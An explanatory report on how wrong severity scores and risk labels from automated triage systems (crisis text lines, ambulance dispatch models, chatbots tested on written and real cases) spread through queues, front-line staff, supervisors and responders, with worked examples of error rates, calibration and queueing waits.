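# How a wrong severity score or risk label spreads from an automated triage system to staff and emergency responders

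## The chain from a score to an emergency response

Automated triage is the use of software to sort people by how urgently they need help. Traditionally, a nurse at the door of an emergency department or a call-taker on an emergency line asks a few questions and decides who goes first. Emergency services, crisis lines, hospitals and schools now use software for part of this work. The software takes in a text message, a phone call, a patient's vital signs or a camera image and computes a severity score, a number for how urgent or dangerous the case is. Staff often see only a risk label, such as "low acuity" (not urgent) or "armed person", which the software attaches when the score passes a fixed value called the threshold. People can also enter these labels by hand.

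A wrong score causes harm only when someone acts on it. In an emergency service, several people act in turn, each relying on what the previous person handed over. A failure pathway is the route from an error at one point to harm at another, and most of these pathways have the same five links.

| Link | What goes in | Who acts | What goes on to the next link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | Messages, a call, vital signs or an image | The model | A number, usually turned into a label |
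| Queue | The score or label, and everyone else who is waiting | Software that orders the waiting list | A place in line, and so a waiting time |
| Front-line decision | The person's own answers, plus the label | A call-taker, nurse, counsellor or guard | An assessment, with or without a request to escalate |
| Authorisation | The front-line assessment, sometimes the label again | A supervisor | Approval or refusal |
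| Dispatch | The supervisor's report | A dispatcher at an emergency centre | Responders, and a message telling them what to expect |

Not every service has all five steps. In a hospital waiting room, the chain can end at the third, and some services let front-line staff call responders without asking anyone.

### The five links at Crisis Text Line

Crisis Text Line, an American non-profit that supports people in distress by text message, has publicly described each link in this chain. It opened in 2013 and has held more than 11 million conversations in the United States, according to its home page, *24/7 Free Confidential Mental Health Support*. People reached out over 1.5 million times in 2025, more than in any earlier year, according to its *Annual Trends*. Most of what it has published about its model dates from 2017 to 2020, so the hit rates below are for older software. Its accounts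 of the human steps are more recent.

The chain begins when someone texts Crisis Text Line at 741741. An automatic reply asks what is going on, and software scores the answer. *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, a post by the organisation from about 2017, explains that the software at first searched the opening messages for 50 words, such as "die", "cut" and "suicide". Any match labelled the conversation "Code Orange", moved it to the top of the queue and highlighted it in orange for counsellors. The list flagged "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" but missed "I am walking towards the bridge". The organisation then trained a statistical model on phrases from conversations that counsellors had afterwards rated as high-risk. On more than 45,000 new conversations, the model cut false alarms by 52% but misses by only 13%.

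The next version was a set of neural networks. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis*, from about 2018, reports that this version identified 86% of the people at severe imminent risk of suicide. The organisation defines imminent risk as wanting to die, having a specific plan and the means to carry it out, and intending to do so very soon. At that time the model used only the opening messages, so it had to classify people before anyone had asked them about a plan or a timeframe.

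The score directly changes the order of the queue. Crisis Text Line's *Privacy Policy* (2025) still allows automated processes to set the order in which texters reach a counsellor, according to urgency. The order matters most when texters outnumber counsellors, and *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, an essay by someone who took part in the organisation's decisions, gives these spikes in demand as the reason for triage. In early 2020 Crisis Text Line put the average wait of high-risk texters at 25 seconds, while its fuller description of the procedure gives a figure of less than a minute. The current target for texters in general is under five minutes, according to Crisis Text Line's *Frequently Asked Questions*, with longer waits at busy times such as late at night.

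Without scores, services take people in order of arrival, which also harms some of them. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* describes how urgent messages get stuck behind less urgent ones. The National Suicide Prevention Lifeline answered only about 30% of chats and 56% of texts in 2020. The research team behind that paper built a message-scoring system at Cerebral, an American online mental health company, and Stanford HAI's *Using NLP to Detect Mental Health Crises* (2024) reports that waits there fell from 10 hours to under 10 minutes. Services can also prioritize a queue without machine learning. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec's Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform* describes the service's questionnaire, which asks people at risk whether they plan to attempt suicide in the coming minutes or hours. Those who answer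 "yes" enter the queue with a priority rating.

A human first enters the chain at the third link, the counsellor. Crisis Text Line's counsellors are trained volunteers who commit to 200 hours of service, not medical professionals. The organisation says they always ask whether the texter has thoughts of suicide, whatever the opening message was. They then ask about a plan, access to means, and a timeframe of a day or two. If the answers are alarming, the counsellor tries to agree a safety plan with the texter, which may mean putting the means in another room or finding a trusted person to contact. *Text Psychometrics* (Low, Mair and colleagues, 2026), which used the organisation's conversations, reports that the next step for a counsellor who judges the risk to be high is to bring in a supervisor.

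Supervisors are paid staff with a master's degree in a relevant field or equivalent crisis experience. They decide whether life is in immediate danger and whether the texter can stay safe without outside help. Only they can start an "emergency service intervention", which the organisation used to call an "active rescue". A score could also affect these decisions. Low and colleagues suggest that a model that follows the conversation might alert the supervisor earlier or serve as a second opinion, but they present this as a possibility, not as the organisation's plan.

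In the last step, the supervisor contacts a local 911 centre (an American emergency call centre) and passes on the texter's phone number and mobile carrier. Crisis Text Line cannot locate a phone itself, so the centre does that under its own rules. The centre also decides whether to send an ambulance, the fire service, police with mental health training or, in some communities, a mobile crisis unit of a mental health worker and paramedics. The outcome then depends on dispatchers and responders who have not seen the conversation, though Crisis Text Line says it works with dispatchers to make sure they know they are dealing with a mental health crisis.

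Texas Public Radio (2017) reported one case that went through the human part of the chain. A man texted a volunteer, Elisheva Adler, that he was on a bridge. She contacted her supervisor, got the man to give his location so responders could find him, and kept him talking about his child until he wrote that he could hear the responders coming. Much of the rescue depended on his cooperation, and once they began talking, no part of it relied on a model's estimate of his risk.

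Few conversations lead to a rescue. Crisis Text Line had about 20 rescues a day in 2017 and reported 28 a day in early 2020, or 0.82% of conversations. The page with that figure also includes a calculation that implies 0.4%, so at least one of the two is wrong. Crisis Text Line's *A Decade of Impact Report* (2023) found that about 20% of conversations involved some suicidal thoughts and 3% involved imminent risk. Counsellors calmed 69% of the texters at imminent risk without outside help. The remaining 31% of that group is 0.93% of all conversations, which fits the 0.82% figure better than the 0.4% one. If that share held in 2025, that year's volume would mean roughly 40 rescues a day.

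The share may well have risen. The Irish youth organisation spunout, which runs a text line as an affiliate of Crisis Text Line, counted 2,922 emergency interventions between June 2020 and June 2025, or 1.2% of conversations. Its report, *250,000 Conversations* (2026), also describes a 30% rise over the past year and a further jump in early 2026. These are counts of responses, so they don't show how many were necessary or how many people needed one and did not get it.

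### Errors in both directions

Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, so help comes late or never. This is the danger when a service like Seattle's nurse line takes over 911 calls labelled "low acuity". Over-triage means rating a case as more urgent or dangerous than it is. At its worst, it brings a forceful response that nobody needed, as when armed police handcuffed a student at Kenwood High School in Maryland after a false gun alert. Over-triage can also do harm on a crisis line. Crisis Text Line acknowledges that involving law enforcement can itself be a risk, particularly for Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour.

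A hypothetical example shows how to count both kinds of error. A service receives 1,000 contacts, of which 100 are urgent, and its model flags some of the 1,000 as urgent.

| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Three measures describe this table, and people often confuse them:

- Sensitivity is the share of urgent cases that the model flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. The other 20 are the under-triaged.
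- The false-positive rate is the share of non-urgent cases that the model flags: 90 of 900, or 10%. Researchers often report its complement, specificity, which here is 90%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that really are urgent: 80 of 170, or 47%.

The first two start from whether a case is truly urgent and measure how often the system classifies such cases correctly. Only the third gives the probability that a flagged case is urgent, which is what a counsellor with a flagged case on the screen needs to know. In this service, that probability is slightly below 50%. Of the 830 unflagged cases, 20 are urgent, about one in 42, so a missing flag is reassuring but far from a guarantee that the case isn't urgent.

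Positive predictive value depends on how common urgent cases are, as well as on the model:

PPV = (sensitivity × share urgent) ÷ (sensitivity × share urgent + false-positive rate × share not urgent)

With the numbers above, that is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. When imminent risk is rare, even a very accurate model can produce a large share of false flags. Medical Xpress (2024) reported a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each for the system at Cerebral. Suppose a model with the same accuracy were used on a line where 3% of contacts were at imminent risk, the share that Crisis Text Line reported. It would correctly flag 2.9% of all contacts and wrongly flag another 2.9%, so half of its flags would be false.

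Lowering the threshold catches some of the 20 missed cases but adds to the 90 false alarms, and raising it has the opposite effect. Akshay Swaminathan, who led data science at Cerebral, told Medical Xpress that the clinical teams who use a model should choose the threshold, not the people who build it. That seems right, because clinicians are better placed than the builders to judge how much each kind of error harms a patient.

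### Why accuracy does not measure harm

Accuracy in the narrow sense is the share of all cases that a model gets right. In the invented service, the model correctly classifies 80 urgent and 810 non-urgent cases out of 1,000, so its accuracy is 89%. A model that flagged nobody would score 90% but miss every urgent case. Crisis Text Line published an accuracy of 90.2% for its model of about 2017, which is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the 45,000 test conversations were high-risk. The changes in false alarms and misses are more informative.

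The full table of errors covers only the first link in the chain. What happens to the 90 false alarms and the 20 missed cases depends on everyone further along. Suppose two services run the same model. In the first, counsellors question every contact in the same way, whatever the label. They escalate 30 of the 90 false alarms, supervisors approve 3 of those, and the counsellors' questions reveal 15 of the 20 missed cases. In the second, staff trust the label. They escalate 81 of the 90 false alarms, supervisors approve 73 of those, and nobody asks the unflagged contacts anything that would reveal the 20 missed cases.

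| | First service | Second service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the model | 89% | 89% |
| Responses nobody needed | 3 | 73 |
| Urgent cases still missed | 5 | 20 |

The staff figures are also invented, but they illustrate how much the harm can vary while the model stays the same. The harm also depends on how long texters wait. On a quiet night, a missed texter reaches a counsellor almost as fast as a flagged one, so the delay matters little in the 15 recovered cases. During a spike, the same 15 texters may wait so long that the recovery comes too late. An unneeded visit by armed officers who expect a weapon can also do more harm than one by a mental health worker, though each counts as one false alarm.

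Low and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a model to predict which texters with suicidal thoughts would receive an emergency intervention. They tested it on 2,358 real conversations, 206 of which had led to one. They note that low precision (positive predictive value) is common when the outcome is rare, and that a missed case on this line is less harmful than it might be elsewhere because the texter is still talking to a counsellor. In their view, whether to use such a model depends on its net benefit. This requires weighing the benefits of emergency interventions against their harms, which may differ between populations.

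## How a score comes to be wrong, and what is lost when it becomes a label

In an emergency, a model produces a score even though much of the information it needs is missing. Callers don't know a stranger's age, staff skip questions to save time, and a patient may need treatment before anyone measures their blood pressure.

### Missing, misheard and false inputs

When a field is empty, the software has to fill it with something. Zero is a particularly bad choice if it is a believable answer. A simple check would catch a heart rate of zero in a patient who is talking, but zero previous suicide attempts looks normal. If a database fails to respond and the software enters a zero, someone with three earlier attempts gets the score of someone with none, and staff see nothing unusual. An input fault distorted the scores of a child-protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

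Replacing missing data with a typical value is safer than replacing it with zero, but it can still mislead. Wang, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Machine Learning-based Ambulance Dispatch Triage Model for Emergency Medical Services*, used the records of 361,506 emergency cases in Singapore. Age was missing from 13.0% of them, so the researchers filled in the median age, which was 61 among patients whose age was recorded. Age influenced the model more than any other input, yet a baby and a 90-year-old whose ages were missing would both have been entered as about 61. For the protocol questions, such as whether the patient was breathing normally, the researchers used a separate value for "not asked", which lets a model treat an unasked question differently from a reassuring answer.

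Missing vital signs also mean different things in different places. *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting* (Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues, 2019) found that at least one vital sign was missing for 34% of the highest-priority ambulance patients in Uppsala, Sweden, compared with 24% of the lowest-priority ones. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite pattern at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, where staff mostly skipped the full set of measurements for patients who clearly weren't very ill. A model trained on the Greek records could learn to associate a missing blood pressure with a mild case, and would then underrate some of the sickest patients in Uppsala.

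Software that works from a live call usually turns the speech into text first. The standard measure of its mistakes is the word error rate, which is the number of words it gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number spoken. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026), a review of the field, reports that the best of three speech models in one study had a word error rate of 42%. In another study, on simulated French emergency calls, extra training on such calls lowered the rate to 16%, compared with 36% for the general-purpose speech model Whisper.

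These averages don't distinguish harmless omissions, such as a dropped "um", from the loss of "not" in "he's not breathing", which turns a sign of cardiac arrest into a report that the patient is breathing. Accents, dialects, distress and background noise can all make speech recognition less accurate, and a call from a frightened person at a roadside may involve several of these. Even a perfect transcript can mislead if the caller is mistaken. The cardiac arrests that one detector missed after it went into use often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing or language barriers.

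Some callers deliberately report emergencies that don't exist, sometimes to send armed police to another person's home ("swatting"). If a model scores only the content of a report and the story resembles a genuine emergency, a high score is the right output for that text, although nobody needs help. Better transcription would not fix this, because catching a hoax takes evidence from outside the report. The model's usual false-positive rate is also a poor guide to how often hoaxes will get high scores, because it comes mostly from sincere callers, whereas a hoaxer can make up the details.

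### Training targets that stand in for need

Developers train a triage model on past cases with a known answer. Records rarely show how urgently someone needed help, so developers use a substitute that services do record, such as hospital admission, transport by ambulance or a past referral. The model then predicts that substitute, and its score can be wrong when the substitute doesn't match how urgently the person needs help.

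Hospital admission depends on much besides urgency. A frail patient with a slow infection may need a bed for a week without needing a fast ambulance. In Uppsala, about half of patients were admitted to a hospital ward whatever their dispatch priority, from 52% at the highest level to 49% at the lowest. Critical care, which Spangler and colleagues defined as intensive care or death in hospital, fell from 15.7% to 4.4% over the same range.

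Death is a flawed target for a different reason, because a patient saved by quick treatment is recorded as a survivor. Spangler and colleagues therefore trained separate models for admission, critical care and death within two days, and averaged their predictions. They argue that three different outcomes are unlikely to share distortions. They weighted the three equally because nobody knows how much each should count towards urgency.

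Wang and colleagues reject transport to hospital as a marker of severity because they consider it neither accurate nor objective. They instead use the rating paramedics gave after examining the patient at the scene, which is a closer measure of need but still a human judgement. Crisis lines have a similar problem with past referrals. Low and colleagues' model, trained on Crisis Text Line conversations, predicts who received an emergency intervention. If a counsellor overlooked a texter in danger, that texter appears in the training data as someone who did not receive one, and a model could repeat the oversight.

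Testing the model against the same target cannot reveal this kind of error. A model that predicted every admission correctly would get a perfect test score, even if using it sent ambulances to the wrong people first.

### Calibration

A score can put people in the right order and still give the wrong probabilities. A model is well calibrated if about 20% of the cases it scores at 20% turn out to be urgent, and likewise for every other score. Suppose that a model scores 1,000 contacts and that the true risk is always twice the score:

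| Score | Contacts | Urgent cases if the score were right | Actual urgent cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 60 |
| 15% | 300 | 45 | 90 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 80 |

A service that uses these scores only to sort a queue loses nothing, because the order is correct. But if the service wants to flag everyone whose risk is at least 20% and sets the threshold at a score of 20%, only the last group gets a flag. The middle group has a true risk of 30%, and its 90 urgent cases are not flagged.

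Calibration can also differ between groups of people. *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index* (Nguyen, 2026) examined 418,025 emergency department stays at one American hospital. Hospital staff use the index to rate patients from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Among patients aged 80 and over, death or early admission to intensive care was 1.96 times as common as expected from the rates for adults under 65 with the same ratings. People assigned these ratings, but a model trained to copy them would probably reproduce the gap. An 85-year-old and a 30-year-old could then have the same label but very different chances of dying.

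### Rarer emergencies and drift

When urgent cases become rarer, flags become less reliable even if the model stays the same. Here is the model from the invented service, which flags 80% of urgent cases and 10% of the rest, on a line where only 10 of the 1,000 contacts are urgent:

| | 100 urgent contacts | 10 urgent contacts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent cases flagged | 80 | 8 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
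| Share of flags that are right | 47% | about 7% |

The number of false alarms rises slightly, because there are now 990 non-urgent contacts that could be flagged by mistake. A counsellor used to nearly half of all flags being real would find that only about one in 13 is. This could happen if a service used a model from a high-risk clinic on a general helpline, or if a publicity campaign brought in many people with milder problems.

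In a randomized trial that Lee and colleagues describe, an automatic alert for cardiac arrest on emergency calls had a sensitivity of 85.0% and a specificity of 97.4%, but only 17.8% of its alerts were right. Those figures imply that roughly one call in 150 involved a cardiac arrest.

Researchers' test sets often have the opposite distortion, with too large a share of emergencies. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports an accuracy of 89% for six models, but 25 of the 50 test cases needed immediate emergency care. Sending every patient to the emergency department would have been right for half of those cases, but it would nearly always be wrong on a general advice line.

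A change in the share of urgent cases is one form of drift, in which conditions move away from those in the training data and the model can lose accuracy. Dispatch vocabulary, protocols and the supply of ambulances also change, so a running service has to keep monitoring its model. Drift isn't always fast, and the Uppsala models, which used data from 2016 and 2017, did about as well on patients from 2018.

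A supplier can also replace the model itself. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) compared older and newer versions of the same chatbots. The newer Gemini Pro was 25 percentage points more accurate overall but 3.6 points less sensitive to emergencies. The newer Claude Sonnet was less accurate overall but caught more emergencies. With 28 emergency cases per chatbot, 3.6 points is one case, so this is weak evidence about either product, but it illustrates why a service shouldn't assume that an upgrade with better overall accuracy is safer.

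### Evidence from emergency calls

Lee and colleagues found 18 studies of artificial intelligence in emergency medical call-taking and dispatch published between January 2021 and August 2026. Eleven of these developed a model and tested it on data from the same source. None of the 11 checked the model's calibration or tested whether it also works on independent data, such as calls from another region. The reviewers rated all 11 at high risk of bias.

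A model could therefore be badly calibrated, or useless in another city, and still have good published results. The missing checks can be done. Spangler and colleagues, whose paper is too old to be included in the review, used routine records to examine calibration and found it adequate. Only two of the 18 studies were randomized trials, and those trials showed no consistent improvement across dispatch outcomes.

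The Singapore model is one of the 11. On cases not used in its training, it over-triaged 31.1%, compared with 45.7% for call-centre staff, and under-triaged 8.1%, compared with 6.7% for staff. For every 1,000 calls, it rated 146 fewer cases too high and 14 more too low. The researchers had tuned the model to match the staff's under-triage rate, and it did so on the training data. Because a gap appeared on other calls from the same service, it could be wider elsewhere.

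### Language models on written cases

Large language models, the software behind chatbots, can also rate urgency. Most structured tests of them use written cases about invented patients, and the researchers decide the correct urgency of each case in advance.

The best-known recent test is of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) used 60 clinician-written cases. They ran each in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, barriers to care, and whether the patient passed on someone else's opinion of the symptoms. For each of the 960 versions, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. Among the cases with a single correct level, it chose too low a level in 33 of 64 responses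 to emergencies (52%) and too high a level in 83 of 128 responses to non-urgent cases (65%). It did not recommend the emergency department in any of those 83 responses.

The 52% is a narrow finding because it comes from only four written cases, all about asthma attacks or diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies, the researchers found no under-triage.

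Two other findings may matter more for a crisis service. In borderline cases, adding a remark such as a friend's reassurance raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. The chatbot's banner directing people to a crisis line appeared in all 16 versions of a case in which a man had thought about taking a lot of pills. When the description also included normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on his risk of suicide, the banner appeared in none of the 16.

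Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the 60 cases in their basic versions to six other models. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged the four emergency cases in 17% of responses. The rate was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases as ordinary patient messages and allowed free-text answers, and 21% when they used the same messages but required a single letter as the answer. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage recommended care just one level below the emergency department, typically on the same day. The clinician who audited a sample of answers disagreed with the original study's emergency rating for asthma.

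The answer format can change the measured error rate about as much as a change of model might, so 52% can't be taken as the share of real emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so their results don't show that it triages accurately.

In psychiatry, by contrast, most errors were over-triage. When Weilnhammer and colleagues gave 15 chatbots 112 written cases, 763 of the 786 errors were of this kind. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). But each message contained every fact needed for the decision, and the median length was 564 words. Someone in a crisis is unlikely to write such a long and complete message, and the researchers want further tests in which the chatbot must ask for the information.

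*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three newer models on breathing problems and found far less over-triage, between 5.3% and 7.3%. Under-triage ranged from 4.7% to 13.3% overall, but on high-risk cases it was 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1.

### Language models on real patients

Tests on real patients include the gaps and odd combinations of symptoms that written cases tend to leave out. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026) compared ratings by two chatbots and the triage nurses with physicians' ratings of 1,505 children at an Istanbul hospital in spring 2025. ChatGPT 4o overestimated and underestimated urgency less often than the nurses did. Grok 3 recognized 126 of the 129 critical children, but only 37% of the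 children it rated as critical were. The study left out ambulance arrivals and injuries, and no child had the most urgent rating, so it covers the easier part of triage.

Nedos and colleagues ran seven models on the records of 39,375 emergency patients in Thessaloniki. Agreement with the physicians' urgency ratings ranged from 0.18 to 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the models generally rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did. The researchers also asked the models which patients needed admission. Instant GPT-5 missed more than three-quarters of the patients whom physicians admitted. Qwen 3 missed about a fifth, but wrongly selected 43% of those whom physicians did not admit.

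| Test | Cases | Rater | Under-triage | Over-triage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Written | ChatGPT Health | 52% of emergencies | 65% of non-urgent cases |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Written | Six models, free-text answers | 10% of all ratings | 12% of all ratings |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Written | 15 chatbots | 5.5% of emergencies | 61% of all other cases |
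| *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* | Written | ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| | | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 6.7% |
| | | Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 7.3% |
| Aygun and colleagues | Real | ChatGPT 4o | 14.8% | 9.1% |
| | | Grok 3 | 16.6% | 36.3% |
| | | Nurses | 34.5% | 12.4% |

The rows in the table can't be ranked against each other because their scales, patients and denominators differ. The answers counted as correct are also less reliable than they look. Aygun and colleagues did not measure how often their physicians agreed with one another, and in the psychiatric study, two clinicians who rated the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time. Some of the "errors" in the table are probably cases on which reasonable clinicians would also disagree.

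Some studies avoid fixed levels by testing only the order of cases. Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, used notes from 228,104 real visits and asked GPT-5-mini which of two children was more urgent. The model was right 73% of the time, and more often when the two differed widely in urgency. Ordering a queue requires this skill, and an error rate of about one in four is high if the comparison decides who waits.

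In both hospital studies, the researchers compared the models' ratings with physicians' judgements, so the studies don't show what would happen if staff or patients acted on the ratings. There is even less prospective evidence from everyday use. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, looked for prospective studies with actual patients and found four. All four tested tools that used fixed rules or decision trees. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2%, and over-triage from 8% to 29%. They found no qualifying study of a machine-learning system or language model.

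### What a label leaves out

Suppose a service labels every case with a score of 0.50 or more "urgent" and the rest "low acuity". Three people have scores of 0.49, 0.51 and 0.97. Staff see the first case as low acuity and the other two as urgent, even though the first two scores are almost identical and the third is much higher. A small input error, such as a median age in place of the real one, can move a score near 0.50 across the threshold and change the label. Spangler and colleagues kept their risk scores as continuous numbers partly to avoid losing the information that labels leave out.

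A label also hides how uncertain the score is. A score of 0.51 produces the same label whether the record is complete or has four empty fields. Some models can report their own confidence, but that doesn't always help. In the psychiatric test, 95.6% of the confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies. In *ELICITED* (2026), an interactive triage test built from health records, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they severely under-triaged a patient. A service would have to check whether its own model does the same before showing confidence ratings to staff, because a false "high" could make a wrong label more persuasive.

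The label also leaves out the reason for the score, which would sometimes have exposed the mistake. In one asthma case, ChatGPT Health's explanation described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, then discounted it, partly because he could still speak in full sentences. A nurse who read that explanation might spot the error, but would have no reasoning to check if shown only "see a doctor within 24–48 hours".

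Conditional advice loses the most when it is reduced to a label. Fraile Navarro and colleagues estimate that 60% of the free-text answers in their test made more urgent care depend on information the model did not have. For a patient with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, the models advised checking blood sugar and ketones now, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or impossible to get. When the researchers had two language models reduce these answers to one of the four levels, many became "within 24–48 hours", which omitted the instruction to go to hospital.

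## What a wrong score does to the queue

Software that orders a waiting list moves flagged people forward and everyone else back. A wrong label therefore leads to wrong waiting times before any counsellor or call-taker can notice the mistake. The size of the error in waiting time depends on how busy the service is and how many other people the model flags. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate the effect of each.

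### Waiting times in a queue with two priorities

In the invented service with 1,000 contacts, the model flags 80 of the 100 urgent contacts and 90 of the 900 others. Suppose 8 contacts arrive each hour and one counsellor answers them, taking an average of 6 minutes each. The counsellor is busy for 48 minutes of every hour, which is a load of 0.8.

Without triage, the counsellor takes people in order of arrival, and a new contact has to wait for two things:

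- The contact in progress. The counsellor is busy 80% of the time, and the contact then has an average of 6 minutes left to run. Three minutes might seem more natural, but the calculation assumes exponential times, meaning many short contacts and a few very long ones, and a newcomer is more likely to arrive during a long one. The average delay from this source, called R here, is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 minutes.
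- The people already in line. Their average number is the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait, a rule known as Little's law. At 6 minutes each, the counsellor needs 0.8 times the average wait to get through them.

If W is the average wait, then W = 4.8 + 0.8 × W, which gives W = 24 minutes.

With triage, the counsellor finishes the contact in progress and then takes the flagged person who has waited longest. Unflagged people get a turn only when no flagged person is waiting. Flagged contacts are 17% of the total, so they take up 0.17 × 0.8 = 0.136 of the counsellor's time. A flagged person waits for the contact in progress and for the flagged people already in line:

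Flagged wait = 4.8 + 0.136 × flagged wait = 4.8 ÷ 0.864 = 5.6 minutes

An unflagged person waits for everyone already in line, flagged or not, and also for any flagged people who arrive later and overtake. The average wait has four parts:

| What an unflagged person waits for | Average minutes |
| --- | --- |
| The contact in progress | 4.8 |
| Flagged people already in line | 0.8 |
| Unflagged people already in line | 18.4 |
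| Flagged people who arrive later and overtake | 3.8 |
| Total (rounded) | 27.8 |

The last two parts themselves depend on the unflagged wait, so the total comes from solving an equation, as before. The general solution is:

Flagged wait = R ÷ (1 − flagged load)

Unflagged wait = R ÷ [(1 − flagged load) × (1 − total load)]

This is the two-class case of a formula that Alan Cobham published in 1954. The formula also works for other distributions of contact length, which change only R. If every contact lasted exactly 6 minutes, R would be 2.4 minutes and all the waits would halve.

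### The missed case is worse off than with no triage

The 20 urgent people whom the model misses are in the unflagged group, so their waits rise from 24 minutes to 27.8. The whole increase comes from flagged people moving ahead of them, and more than half of those flagged people are not urgent.

| Contacts | Number | Wait without triage | Wait with triage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgent, flagged | 80 | 24 min | 5.6 min |
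| Urgent, missed | 20 | 24 min | 27.8 min |
| Not urgent, flagged | 90 | 24 min | 5.6 min |
| Not urgent, not flagged | 810 | 24 min | 27.8 min |
| All urgent | 100 | 24 min | 10.0 min |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 24 min | 24 min |

Urgent cases as a group wait much less, 10 minutes on average. A service that looks only at this average would rightly conclude that triage helps, but it would not see that a fifth of its urgent cases now wait longer than before. The overall average stays at 24 minutes because sorting the queue doesn't give the counsellor any more time, so every minute one person gains is a minute someone else loses.

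The calculation assumes that contacts arrive independently at a steady average rate, that flagged and unflagged contacts take equally long, and that nobody gives up or calls twice. It also assumes that the service has run at the same load long enough for the averages to settle. If urgent conversations take longer than others, as they may well on a crisis line, putting them first raises the overall average wait.

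The assumption of a single counsellor matters most for the wait in minutes. Ten counsellors who share 80 contacts an hour are just as busy, but one of them usually becomes free soon, so a missed case waits only about 1.4 minutes. Unflagged people still wait five times as long as flagged people, because that ratio is 1 ÷ (1 − total load) for any number of counsellors.

### Load multiplies the error

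Because the ratio depends on load, the same mistake by the model costs more as the service gets busier. With one counsellor and the same error rates, the average waits in minutes are:

| Contacts an hour | No triage | Flagged | Missed urgent case | All urgent cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 24.0 | 5.6 | 27.8 | 10.0 |
| 9 | 54.0 | 6.4 | 63.8 | 17.9 |
| 9.5 | 114.0 | 6.8 | 136.0 | 32.6 |

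When demand rises by less than a fifth, from 8 to 9.5 contacts an hour, the missed person's wait becomes almost five times as long. A flagged person's wait rises only from 5.6 to 6.8 minutes, so a manager who watches only how quickly staff reach flagged people would see almost no sign of trouble. This is a reason for caution about figures such as the 25-second average that Crisis Text Line reported for high-risk texters in 2020. If that average covered only texters whom the model had flagged, it doesn't show how long the missed texters waited.

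The 136 minutes is a long-run average that a service would reach only after days at that load. A spike of an hour or two at 9.5 contacts would cause less delay. But in a real emergency, contacts can arrive faster than staff can answer them. The queue then has no stable average wait and grows until demand falls, and unflagged people bear nearly all the delay.

Adding staff helps here too. With ten counsellors and 95 contacts an hour, the load is the same 0.95, but a missed case waits about 12 minutes instead of 136. That is still more than eight times the wait at 80 contacts an hour.

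### False alarms delay other people

At this stage, a false alarm gets someone a quicker answer, but it also reduces the priority that a flag gives. Suppose the model still catches 80 of the 100 urgent cases but flags half of the non-urgent ones, 450 instead of 90. At 8 contacts an hour, the flagged wait rises from 5.6 to 8.3 minutes and the unflagged wait from 27.8 to 41.7. The average wait for an urgent case rises from 10 minutes to 15.

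The extra false alarms make all urgent cases wait longer. Those the model flags queue behind more people who don't need priority, and more people move ahead of those it misses. If the model flagged everybody, the wait would return to 24 minutes for all contacts.

Suppose instead that a lower threshold catches 95 of the 100 urgent cases and wrongly flags 450 others. The average urgent wait rises slightly, from 10.0 minutes to 10.2, even though the model misses 15 fewer people. The 5 it still misses wait almost 43 minutes each, compared with about 28 for the original 20. Which threshold is better depends on how quickly harm grows with waiting, which neither sensitivity nor the average wait measures.

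### Queueing studies of triage software

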